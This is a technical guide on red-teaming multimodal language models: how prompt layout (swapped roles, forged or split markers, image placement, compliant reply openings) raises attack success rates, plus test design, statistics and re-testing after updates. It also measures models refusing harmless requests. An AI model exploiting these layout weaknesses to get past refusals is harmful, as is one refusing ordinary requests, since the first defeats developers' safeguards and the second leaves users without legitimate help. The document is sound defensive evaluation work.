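Jiang and colleagues found that Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.02 after adversarial training, and concluded that the training significantly degrades performance. Shayegani and colleagues measured refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions in all eight layouts and accuracy on VQAv2, and concluded that it preserves general utility. The table gives each figure before and after training.

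| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, image in default position | Refusals, average of eight layouts | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 3.46% → 2.12% | 8.27% → 4.04% | 6.66% → 4.28% | 81.53% → 81.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.92% → 5.00% | 3.08% → 5.58% | 2.19% → 5.48% | 67.88% → 63.07% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 1.92% → 5.96% | 7.50% → 7.12% | 9.04% → 7.65% | 62.88% → 71.92% |

Qwen showed no measurable loss and refused fewer harmless requests. LLaVA refused more of them in every layout and lost 4.81 points of accuracy. Phi's average refusal rate fell, mainly because it had been refusing 15% of ordinary instructions in two of the swapped layouts, but its refusals of plain text requests tripled. Refusal rates decreased in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and layout, not in most cases as stated in the preprint.

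All six accuracy figures correspond to whole numbers out of 520, so the VQAv2 test probably had 520 questions. With that many, LLaVA's loss of 25 questions could just barely be due to chance, but Phi's gain of 47 almost certainly isn't. The gain is odd, since the training was meant to change refusals. Fine-tuning on normal answers may have taught Phi the style of answer that VQAv2 marks as correct, which could also have hidden a loss elsewhere. A separate reward model that scores answer quality likewise rated Phi's answers higher after training and LLaVA's lower, and it rated Qwen's slightly lower.

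The two conclusions disagree less than their wording suggests. Vicuna lost 4% of its original score on MT-Bench, and LLaVA lost 7% on VQAv2, a loss the preprint calls minimal. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but neither figure justifies concluding that only one of the methods reduces performance. LLaVA-1.5-7B is also built on Vicuna, so the model with the clearest loss in the multimodal experiment is closely related to the one in the text-only experiment.

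Vicuna's results also vary. Its five adversarially trained versions scored from 5.26 to 6.36 on MT-Bench, and the best beat the undefended model. Given that spread, a drop of 0.26 measured in single runs is weak evidence that adversarial training generally lowers scores. The two scores below 5.4 are harder to dismiss, and they show that a bad choice of data and epochs can lower the score substantially.

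Training differences may explain some of the rest. The multimodal models trained for one epoch, with normal answers in every layout, whereas Vicuna's main runs repeated a small set of refusals 5 or 20 times. The benchmarks also test different abilities. VQAv2 tests short answers about a picture, which a model could still get right after losing some of its ability to hold a long conversation.

It seems that adversarial training can cause few unnecessary refusals, as it did for Qwen, but the effect varies by model, so developers have to measure it on their own models. They should test borderline requests as well as everyday instructions, such as those in Alpaca. A blank image made some models refuse many more borderline requests without affecting how they handled everyday instructions, so testing only on Alpaca could miss most of the unnecessary refusals.

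Wei and colleagues found that accuracy can depend on the order of image and text, so it also needs to be measured in more than one layout. The preprint gives a single VQAv2 figure for each model. A model might learn to refuse correctly in an unusual layout but still answer ordinary questions badly there.

### Training on some changes and testing on others

Training on every layout becomes impractical as models accept more kinds of input. Shayegani and colleagues note that the number of possible arrangements grows combinatorially. With two role orders and four states for each attachment, as in their experiment, n attachments give

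2 × 4ⁿ

layouts. That is 8 for one image, 32 for an image and a sound clip, and 128 for three attachments, before counting the order of attachments that share a position. A developer will have to leave some out, so it makes sense to leave some out on purpose and test them.

The eight existing layouts are enough for a first experiment. A developer can train on the six that leave the start of the reply free and test on the two Out layouts, which are a demanding choice because they raised the ASR on all three undefended models. The comparison needs three fine-tuned copies of the model:

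1. **Held-out copy:** trains on harmful and harmless requests in the six layouts.
2. **Full copy:** trains on the same requests in all eight layouts, to show how much protection direct practice gives.
3. **Control copy:** trains on the same requests in the standard layout, with and without an image, to show how much comes from extra safety training alone.

All three should get the same number of training examples and updates. The test should use new requests and photographs, because otherwise the results could reflect memorized training data. Harmful and harmless requests should also have similar opening words, to avoid the shortcut that Chen and colleagues found in VLGuard.

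The developer then measures each copy's ASR in the two Out layouts and calculates the share of the available protection that transferred:

T = (ASR_control − ASR_held-out) / (ASR_control − ASR_full)

T is 1 if training on the six layouts protected the model as well as training on the Out layouts themselves, and 0 if it added nothing to ordinary safety training. Phi's judge-scored ASR with normal roles and the image in the Out position was 1.92% after training on all eight layouts. If the control copy had an ASR of 45% and the held-out copy 20%, for example, T would be 25 / 43.08, or 0.58. The formula is unreliable when the control and full copies have nearly the same ASR, but ordinary safety training would then already be enough for that layout.

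A high T can still be misleading, since a model that refused everything in unfamiliar layouts would score perfectly. The developer should therefore also report how often the model refuses harmless requests in the held-out layouts. If that rate rises along with refusals of harmful requests, the model has learned to refuse unfamiliar layouts instead of recognising harm.

One split says little about other changes, so the experiment has to be repeated with a different change left out each time:

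| Held-out change | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Image where the reply begins | the six other layouts | the two Out layouts |
| Image after the request | the six other layouts | the two End layouts |
| Role swap | the four layouts with normal roles | the four with swapped roles |
| A new combination | all layouts except swapped roles with the image at the end | that one layout |
| Foreign template | all eight layouts in the model's own template | the same layouts in another model's template |
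| Missing markers | all eight layouts with their markers | the request and image without markers |
| Overflow | all eight layouts | the standard layout with opening words added to the reply |

These tests differ in how far they depart from the model's training. The new combination joins the role swap and the end position, which the model was trained on separately. An overflow is much more remote because it starts the reply with words of compliance, which none of the eight layouts includes. A defence may well pass the first test and fail the second, so a claim that a model resists "unseen" layouts means little without a list of the changes left out of training.

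Placing the image in the middle of the request would be another useful held-out change, since the eight layouts put it only before or after the text. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (Gan, 2026) varied only the position of the images in prompts to leading open models. Performance was best with the images at the start or end and collapsed when they were anywhere in between. A low ASR with the image in the middle could therefore mean that the model had failed to follow the request. Checking this would require measuring the model's accuracy on harmless questions with the image in the same position.

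Held-out results lose their value once the developer acts on them. If a model fails on foreign templates and the developer adds some to the training data, foreign templates are no longer a held-out change. At least one family of changes should stay unused until the training method is final.

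## Choosing the conditions to test

A tester can rarely try every structural change a system might receive, because the changes can also be combined. The tester therefore has to choose a manageable number of conditions that make it possible to identify what caused a failure. The example below uses a model that accepts text, images, audio and video, and whose weights the tester can run directly.

### The reference input

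The plan starts with one exact baseline prompt, normally the one the product sends for an ordinary request. The tester should save this prompt as the model receives it, including the token IDs, the system message and any attached files. The same marker can reach the model as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones, so Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the token IDs alongside the text. Before generating any replies, they also checked that the compared prompts decoded to identical bytes, contained reserved tokens only where intended, and had equal token counts where the design required it.

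Attached files need similar checks. *The Uncontrolled Variable* verified before each run that every request in a condition included the same image file. Its experiments used blank white canvases of different sizes, including 512 by 512 and 1,024 by 768 pixels. Canvas size affected refusals on Qwen3-VL-8B, so a plan that specifies only "a blank image" omits the size, which can change the result.

### Factors, levels and impossible combinations

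A factor is anything the tester varies, and its levels are the values it can take. The example has five:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Image | absent, start of the message, end of the message, start of the reply |
| Audio | the same four |
| Video | the same four |
| Template | native, another model's, native with one added character |
| Roles | normal, swapped |

The table leaves some details for the tester to settle. Here, attachments in the same position always appear in the order image, audio, video. The added character comes directly after the final role marker, before any attachment placed there.

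An attachment could go almost anywhere in a long request, so the tester has to choose a few positions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends dividing a range into groups that the system should treat alike and testing one value from each. It also recommends testing both sides of every boundary, where programming errors are more common. The final role marker is one such boundary. On Phi-3.5-vision, moving the image from just before the marker to just after it sharply raised the attack success rate.

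Some combinations of conditions are impossible. An absent image has no position, so the table treats presence and position as one factor. A template from a text-only model has no image placeholder, so the tester should use a template from a model that accepts the same attachments as the model being tested.

Kuhn and colleagues warn against writing the full list of tests and then deleting the impossible ones, because each test also covers other combinations. In their example, ten tests covered every pair of options for a program that had to run on several platforms. Two of the tests paired Internet Explorer with an operating system that did not support it, but deleting them would have removed the only test of Linux with the IPv6 network protocol. Instead, they entered the restriction into ACTS, NIST's free planning tool, which produced nine valid tests covering all the pairs that could occur.

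### Why one change at a time is not enough

Changing one factor at a time from a text-only prompt takes 12 further tests. These show the effect of each change alone but miss failures that require two changes. When Shayegani and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, the attack success rate stayed below 10% when they only swapped the roles or only added an image at the end, but rose to about a third when they did both.

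*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured this gap for accuracy on harmless questions about images. It used five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text error, such as typing mistakes, each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests with a single change and 400 joint tests with one change to the image and one to the text. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but it failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of them. For one question, it correctly answered "black" when only the image was blurred and when only characters in the question were altered, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

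Only 0.5% of the joint tests on those 540 questions failed, so an average over all conditions would have hidden the problem. These rates do not carry over to refusals or layout changes, but they show that a model can pass every test that makes one change at a time and still fail on many of the same questions when changes are combined.

Testing every combination would close the gap, but the example has

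4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 384

combinations. With 520 harmful and 520 harmless requests in each, the model would have to write 399,360 replies. At five seconds per reply, the time that *STELLAR* (2026) assumes in a similar calculation for language-model applications, this would take 23 days. A fourth attachment with four states would extend it to three months.

### Covering every pair with 16 tests

Pairwise testing requires every level of each factor to appear at least once with every level of every other factor. A set of tests that achieves this is a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* writes a covering array as CA(N; t, k, v), where N is the number of tests, k the number of factors and v the number of levels per factor. For any t factors, all vᵗ combinations of their levels must appear in the array. Pairwise testing is the case t = 2. Covering arrays can also be used when factors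 have different numbers of levels.

The example needs at least 16 tests, because the image and audio states form 16 pairs and each test covers only one pair. Sixteen tests are also enough, and the grid below lists them. The rows give the image's state and the columns give the audio's. Each cell is one test and lists the video's state, the template and the roles.

| Image ↓ / Audio → | Absent | Start | End | Reply |
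|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Absent** | absent, native, normal | start, added character, swapped | end, native, normal | reply, foreign, swapped |
| **Start** | start, foreign, normal | absent, native, swapped | reply, added character, normal | end, native, swapped |
| **End** | end, added character, swapped | reply, native, normal | absent, foreign, swapped | start, native, normal |
| **Reply** | reply, native, swapped | end, foreign, normal | start, native, swapped | absent, added character, normal |

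The video states form a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. Every video state therefore meets every image state and every audio state. Two more Latin squares determine the template and the roles. To build all three, number the image state x and the audio state y from 0 to 3, in the order shown, and calculate

video = x + y
template = x + 2y
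roles = x + 3y

This uses the arithmetic of a four-element field. The sum of two numbers has a 1 in each binary place where they differ and a 0 elsewhere, so 1 + 3 = 2. In multiplication, 2 × 2 = 3, 2 × 3 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 2. If any two of the resulting squares are overlaid, every pair of numbers appears exactly once.

The last two squares have more numbers than their factors have levels, so some levels get two numbers. The native template gets 0 and 3, the foreign template gets 1, and the added character gets 2. Normal roles get 0 and 1, and swapped roles get 2 and 3. Merging numbers repeats some pairs but never removes any. Wan and Wang built their 25-test arrays the same way, starting with five symbols and merging them where a factor had only four levels.

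The top-left cell is the text-only reference, which is also one of the 13 single-change tests, so those and the 16 pairwise tests make 28 different conditions. At five seconds per reply, they take about 40 hours. Both sets are useful because most of the pairwise tests change several things at once, so a failure in one of them does not show which change caused it.

### What pairwise tests can miss

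The grid's 16 tests cover all 114 pairs of levels but only 156 of the 376 possible three-way combinations. For example, two tests swap the roles and put the image at the end, but neither uses the native template, so the grid would miss a failure that depended on all three levels. Qwen2-VL's ASR rose sharply with this combination. A different assignment of numbers would include it but leave out others, so the tester should add any layout already known to be risky as a separate test, which brings the total here to 29 conditions.

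Covering every three-way combination takes 64 tests, since image, audio and video alone have 64 combinations. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how often three factors combine to cause a failure. In conventional software, Kuhn and colleagues found that most failures came from one or two factors. In a NASA database system, single values triggered 67% of failures, tests of pairs would have caught 93%, and tests of triples 98%. But they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

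*TestifAI* (2026), which is about testing neural networks, also describes the importance of small combinations as an assumption behind the method. Refusals in multimodal models may not follow the same pattern, so the software results are a reason to start with pairs but only weak evidence that pairs are enough.

Wan and Wang's results are less encouraging. Some questions passed every single-change test but failed some joint test. Running 25 pairwise tests found 53% of these questions on Qwen2.5-VL and 57% on Qwen3-VL. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found 80% on both. After covering the pairs, a tester should therefore use any remaining tests on layouts that have made other models fail, such as those with an attachment at the start of the reply.

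Automated search is another option. *STELLAR* uses evolutionary search, which creates new tests by varying and recombining earlier ones, and reports finding more failures than combinatorial testing did. However, a search that finds no failures may not have tested every pair of conditions.

### A control for each factor

An altered condition can differ from the reference in more than one way. Comparing it with a control that shares the unwanted differences isolates the change of interest.

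| Factor | Altered condition | Control | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image position | image after the request | same image in its usual place | the effect of adding an image |
| Image presence | blank image | no image, then a second uninformative image | a reaction to one particular picture |
| Marker encoding | markers split into ordinary tokens | reserved markers, with the same number of extra tokens elsewhere | the effect of extra tokens |
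| Template | another model's template | native template with the same system message | the effect of a different system message |
| Roles | both markers swapped | only the final marker changed | the effect of writing as the user |

The position control can change the conclusion considerably. On LLaVA-1.5, about half of the apparent effect of putting an image at the end came from adding an image, not from its position.

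To test the effect of an image's presence, the tester should use one uninformative image throughout and then repeat the test with another. A further control replaces the image with harmless filler text of the same token length. *The Uncontrolled Variable* used filler that did not mention images or attachments, because such a mention can itself affect refusals.

For encoding, Zhan and colleagues also varied where they placed the control's extra tokens. Their main control split ordinary words at the start of the tool result, typically about 25 tokens before the first forged marker. Disruption right beside the marker might have had a larger effect, so they also split the text just before and just after it. Splitting before the marker changed the estimated effect of the reserved tokens by at most 1.4 points. Splitting after it lowered the estimate by more than 3 points only on Llama-3.1, where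 the estimate remained above 40. These controls require access to the token IDs, so a tester cannot run them through an interface that accepts only text.

### Harmless requests and reserved changes

A test needs a known correct result, but for many programs the correct result is hard to determine for every combination of inputs. Changing only a prompt's structure avoids much of this difficulty because the wording of the request stays the same, so the model should refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one in every layout.

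Each condition, including the controls, needs both harmful and harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL refused 3.46% of ordinary instructions in the text-only layout but 10.96% with swapped roles and the image at the start of the reply. The harmless set should include everyday and borderline requests, as well as questions that the model can answer only by using the attachment, to check that it can still follow requests in each layout.

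The tester should hold some changes back before the developers of a defence see the plan, because a short, fixed list can make a defence look much better than it is. On GLM-4.5, for example, splitting forged markers kept the attack success rate to 26.3% against the six spellings that Zhan and colleagues had fixed in advance, but the rate was 70.4% for the most effective spelling they found by searching.

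The reserve should contain at least one entirely new kind of change, such as an attachment in the middle of the request, along with new versions of familiar ones, such as a second foreign template. The tester can also draw at random from the 355 combinations that the 29 chosen conditions leave out. If h of n combinations fail, the probability that b random tests include at least one failure is

P = 1 − C(n − h, b) / C(n, b)

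where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. Wan and Wang use this formula to calculate what random testing would find. With 30 tests from the 355, P is 84% if 20 combinations fail but only 16% if two do. A random sample without failures is therefore reasonable evidence against a widespread weakness, but weak evidence against a rare one.

Someone other than the defence's developers should keep the reserved tests. NIST does this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, which began in July 2026 and tests models on hidden examples so that developers cannot train on them. However, its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not refusals.

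### Testing the interface and testing the model

Testing through the public interface measures how exposed the product is now, with the provider's template, tokenizer and filters in place. Testing the model directly shows what could happen if the interface changed. The same test plan works for both, but many of the planned variations may be impossible to test through the interface.

Suppose a chat interface keeps attachments in the order the caller sends them but fixes the template, the roles and the start of the reply. Each attachment can then be absent, at the start of the message or at the end. This leaves 27 combinations instead of 384, and nine tests cover every pair of settings. If users can type imitation markers in a message, the tester should add those as another factor.

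*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that adversarial tests should follow a product's own safety requirements and use realistic threats. On that view, a claim about a product should rest mainly on tests run through its interface.

However, passing the interface tests may be weak evidence that the model itself is robust. For example, tests through OpenAI's own interface could not have revealed the weakness that Jiang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 when they removed its markers through Microsoft's Azure service. An operator who later accepts completion requests, or lets callers write the start of a reply, may expose a weakness that callers could not reach through the old interface. Testing the model directly shows which of these changes would be dangerous. The operator should also repeat the interface tests whenever the server or template changes.

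If the two tests give different results for the same prompt, the provider's software may be the cause. When the model's weights are public, a tester can check this by running the model on a separate server, as *The Uncontrolled Variable* does in its Gemma-3-12B comparison.

### Official guidance

Official guidance on AI testing treats prompt format mainly as a setting to choose and record. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use a format close to real use when predicting how a product will perform. They may adapt the format to the model when measuring what it is capable of. This advice fits the distinction between interface tests and model tests, but the document mainly concerns capabilities and excludes refusal testing and other adversarial tests.

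The NAAIMES guidance builds on a NIST draft about benchmark tests of language models. NIST invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for assessing AI systems, including multimodal models. Testers are meant to adapt it to each application.

No official guidance seems to exist yet on how to vary a multimodal prompt's layout when measuring refusals. NIST's 2010 guide explains how to combine factors, but testers have to choose the factors themselves. A claim that a system is "robust to prompt format" therefore has no standard meaning, and a buyer should ask which factors were tested, the values used for each, and the combinations covered.

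## Running the test and reading the result

Comparing two conditions shows the effect of the layout only if the layout is all that differs between them. Replies vary by chance, servers change and judges make mistakes, so a tester has to keep these from looking like effects of the layout, and then decide whether the remaining difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Collecting the replies

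The tester should send the same requests in every condition. The tester can then compare each request's results across conditions, so one layout cannot look worse than another just because the other received a few unusually easy requests.

All the conditions should also run in one session. In the experiments for *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 54% and 53% of the same borderline requests in three separate jobs with identical prompts. A tester who took one condition from the first job and another from the second could find a three-point difference that layout did not cause.

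Mixing the conditions in one batch gives further protection, because any temporary change on the server then affects both. As a check, the researchers shuffled requests with and without an image into a single batch of 200. The image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals by 42 points in the mixed batch and by 38 when each condition had its own batch. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 18 and 22 points. Separate batches sent at the same time therefore seem good enough for detecting large effects, but a four-point discrepancy would matter if the effect were only five points.

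The tester should log the final token IDs when the server returns them because, as Zhan and colleagues showed, identical text can reach the model as different tokens. A hosted service may report only the prompt's token count, but this is still a useful check on images because the server's resizing settings can determine how many tokens an image becomes. If two servers report different counts for the same prompt and image, the model probably received different inputs.

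The log should also include every complete reply, the judge's full output and the limit on reply length. Shayegani and colleagues stopped replies at 256 tokens, while the limit in *The Uncontrolled Variable* was 16,384. A short limit can cut off a reply before the harmful content appears.

### Why temperature 0 needs repeated runs

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, but the same prompt can still produce different replies. Servers process requests in batches, and the batching changes the order of the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

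Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful text-only requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
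|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The judge caused some of these changes. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the judge gave the identical replies mixed labels. With Llama-3.1, this happened for only one of 643 requests. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

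Larsen also measured how well a single reply represents a model's usual behaviour. On Llama-3.1, one reply matched the majority label of the five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three replies raised the figure at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each reply is one of the five used to determine the majority label.

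One run at temperature 0 may be enough for a rough attack success rate (ASR), but a comparison between layouts can depend on a few requests. Repeating each comparison, as Zhan and colleagues did, guards against this.

If the product uses a higher temperature, the tester should use it too, because users can try again after a refusal. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs produced at least one full answer in 20 replies. For half of those 454, an attacker could expect a full answer within about two attempts. A useful measure for such a product is the share of requests that succeed at least once in a fixed number of attempts, the same in every condition.

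The choice of requests also affects the noise. Llama-3.1 was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. Reporting copyright requests separately keeps their noise from obscuring a clearer result on the rest.

### Scoring the replies

String matching and a judge model can give very different results on altered layouts, so the tester should apply both to every reply. A second judge is also useful. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 replies, and one labeled 5.6% as full answers while the other labeled 8.3%. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, ASRs from different judges differed by a factor of two to four on the same stored replies. ASRs from different judges are therefore not comparable.

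Researchers often measure agreement between two scorers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The main judge in *The Uncontrolled Variable* reached a kappa of 0.79 against human labels for refusals and 0.68 for harmful content. When one label is very rare, kappa can be low despite high agreement. On two sets with almost no harmful answers, two judges agreed on 97% to 98% of replies, but kappa was only 0.49 and 0.56. The tester should therefore also report the number of disagreements.

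A judge that makes more mistakes in one layout than in others can create a false effect, while one that is equally strict in every condition distorts the comparison little. Detecting uneven errors requires people to label a random sample of replies from each condition without seeing the condition or the judge's verdict. *The Uncontrolled Variable* used about 50 replies per condition, and its estimate of the judge's extra error was uncertain by about 12 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 200 replies per condition.

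People should also read every pair of replies in which the judge's verdict changed between layouts. There are usually few of these, and the statistical test depends entirely on them.

### Counting the requests that change

The exact McNemar test compares two conditions that use the same requests. It ignores every request with the same outcome in both and counts the rest in two groups: those that went from refused to answered, and those that went the other way. If the layout has no effect, a changed request is equally likely to be in either group, like the result of a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

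p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of changed requests, k is the size of the smaller group, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If the two groups are the same size, p is 1.

Suppose a new layout turns 6% of requests from refused to answered and 1% from answered to refused. With 100 requests, the groups contain six and one, so p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 128 = 0.125. The same percentages give much stronger evidence in a larger test:

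| Requests | Refused, then answered | Answered, then refused | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 300 | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 |

The results with 200 and 300 requests are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But a tester who compares 16 altered layouts with the reference would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent and no layout had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 16 = 0.0031, and only the result with 300 requests remains significant. It would also remain significant, narrowly, at the threshold of 0.0018 for the 28 comparisons in the full 29-condition plan.

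Holm's method is less strict but still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 16, the next with 0.05 / 15, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *The Uncontrolled Variable* used it for most groups of tests. Gemma-3-12B's increase in refusals (ten changes against one, p = 0.012) was no longer significant after the correction. The researchers acknowledge that they grouped the tests only after collecting the data. A tester should fix the list of comparisons before collecting data, because otherwise they could easily choose a grouping that favours a particular result.

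The exact test also tends to give p-values that are too large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p variant, which counts half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.070, 0.0074 and 0.0009 for the three rows, so the conclusions stay the same here.

Even 300 requests may be too few, because the table uses counts that match the true percentages exactly, and counts in a real test would vary. With true rates of 6% and 1%, a test with 300 requests would pass the 0.0031 threshold only about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for a test with 400.

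Repeated runs cannot replace these extra requests. If a tester ran 100 requests five times and added up the results, six changes in one direction and one in the other could become 30 and five, with a p-value of about 0.00002. That p-value would be misleading because the same seven requests would have produced all 35 changes. The tester should either take the majority outcome for each request or analyse each run separately.

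Across 300 requests, the net increase in answered requests is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. The p-value does not measure the size of this effect.

The interval matters even more when the result is not significant. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the word "file" with "image" in a system message changed the outcome of 12 requests in one direction and 13 in the other, so p was 1. The data were still consistent with an effect of about 11 points. To claim that a layout makes no difference, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough requests to rule it out.

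### What zero successes show

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed occasionally in use. If the true success rate is q, the probability of no successes in N independent requests is (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

After adversarial training, Qwen2-VL had an ASR of zero on 520 AdvBench requests and 200 HarmBench requests. The upper bound on the true ASR is about 0.6% for AdvBench and 1.5% for HarmBench, so the AdvBench result is still consistent with a model that answers one in 200 harmful requests of that kind.

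Similar requests weaken the bound because they are not independent. Larsen removed near-duplicates from AdvBench by comparing the spelling of the requests, which left 491 of 520. That barely changes the bound, but it misses requests that ask for the same thing in different words. If requests come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

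For example, if AdvBench consisted of groups of five requests with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, its 520 requests would count as about 173 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 1.7%. Running the same 520 requests in seven layouts does not produce 3,640 independent requests either.

Scoring errors weaken the bound further. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, a 0.6% bound on the rate of flagged answers becomes a bound of about 0.7% on the rate of harmful answers.

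The bound applies only to the tested layouts and to requests like those in the test. Testing more requests in the standard layout cannot bound the success rate in an untested layout.

### What to report

An attacker would choose the layout that works best, so the report should give the ASR for the worst condition beside the average over layouts. Qwen2-VL's ASR on AdvBench, measured by string matching, averaged 22% over Shayegani and colleagues' seven altered layouts with the firearms photograph, but it ranged from 5.38% to 42.50%. The highest of many noisy results is probably too high, so the tester should run that condition again with new requests and report both the original and the new result.

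Each attack success rate should appear beside the benign refusal rate for the same condition. Everyday and borderline requests should have separate refusal rates, because a combined rate would depend on the proportion of each in the test set.

The report should give how many requests changed in each direction, so that readers can recalculate every McNemar p-value. It should also list which conditions the developers trained on or saw in advance, and which the tester held out.

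If the tester runs the model on their own server, the report should give the exact weights, the server and library versions, the tokenizer settings and the full text of the template. *The Uncontrolled Variable* lists the repository of each open model and the server version, vLLM 0.25.0. For a hosted model, the report should give the exact model identifier and the dates of the test, because the provider may change its software without changing the identifier.

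### Testing again after an update

A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. A two-phase evaluation published in 2026 compared two generations of models from four developers using the same 726 adversarial prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, wrote the prompts as 363 pairs, each with an image version and a text-only version. Seventeen people rated the older models' replies and twelve rated the newer models', giving 82,256 ratings in total on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful".

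| Older model → newer model | ASR with an image | ASR with text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

With images, the ASR rose for two developers and fell for the other two. A buyer who had tested GPT-4o could not have assumed that GPT-5 would be as safe with images. The pairs do not isolate the effect of layout, because the text-only version often had to describe what the picture showed.

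Some of the figures are uncertain because the researchers give a second set of ASRs for the older models, in which GPT-4o scores 6.7% with an image and 4.3% with text only. By those figures, the text-only ASR rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, instead of falling by 4. The change of raters may also have affected the comparison, although the researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences between individual raters.

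Whether GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o also depends on how much harm counts as a failure. The ASRs seem to count any rating above "not at all harmful", including replies with "minor, negligible impact". GPT-5 received more mild and moderate ratings than GPT-4o, but the share rated very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. For Claude, that share rose slightly, from 3.2% to 4.4%.

The way models declined requests also changed. Stock refusals accounted for 63% of GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.4% of GPT-5's, even though 73% of GPT-5's ratings were harmless. A tester who kept using string matching after the update could have counted most of those harmless replies as successful attacks.

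After any change to the model, server, tokenizer or template, the tester should repeat the plan with the same requests so that the old and new results can be compared in pairs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided exact McNemar test to detect a loss of accuracy after a model has been optimised, and the same method works for refusals. The one-sided test counts only evidence that the new version is worse, so its p-value is half that of the two-sided test when most changes are in that direction. With six changes for the worse and one for the better, p is 0.0625 instead of 0.125.

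If the old version of the model is still available, the tester should run it again in the same session as the new one. Otherwise, the same judge should score the stored old replies and the new ones together, so that a change in the judge does not look like a change in the model. The tester also needs to include some new requests, because the developer may have trained the new version on the old requests.
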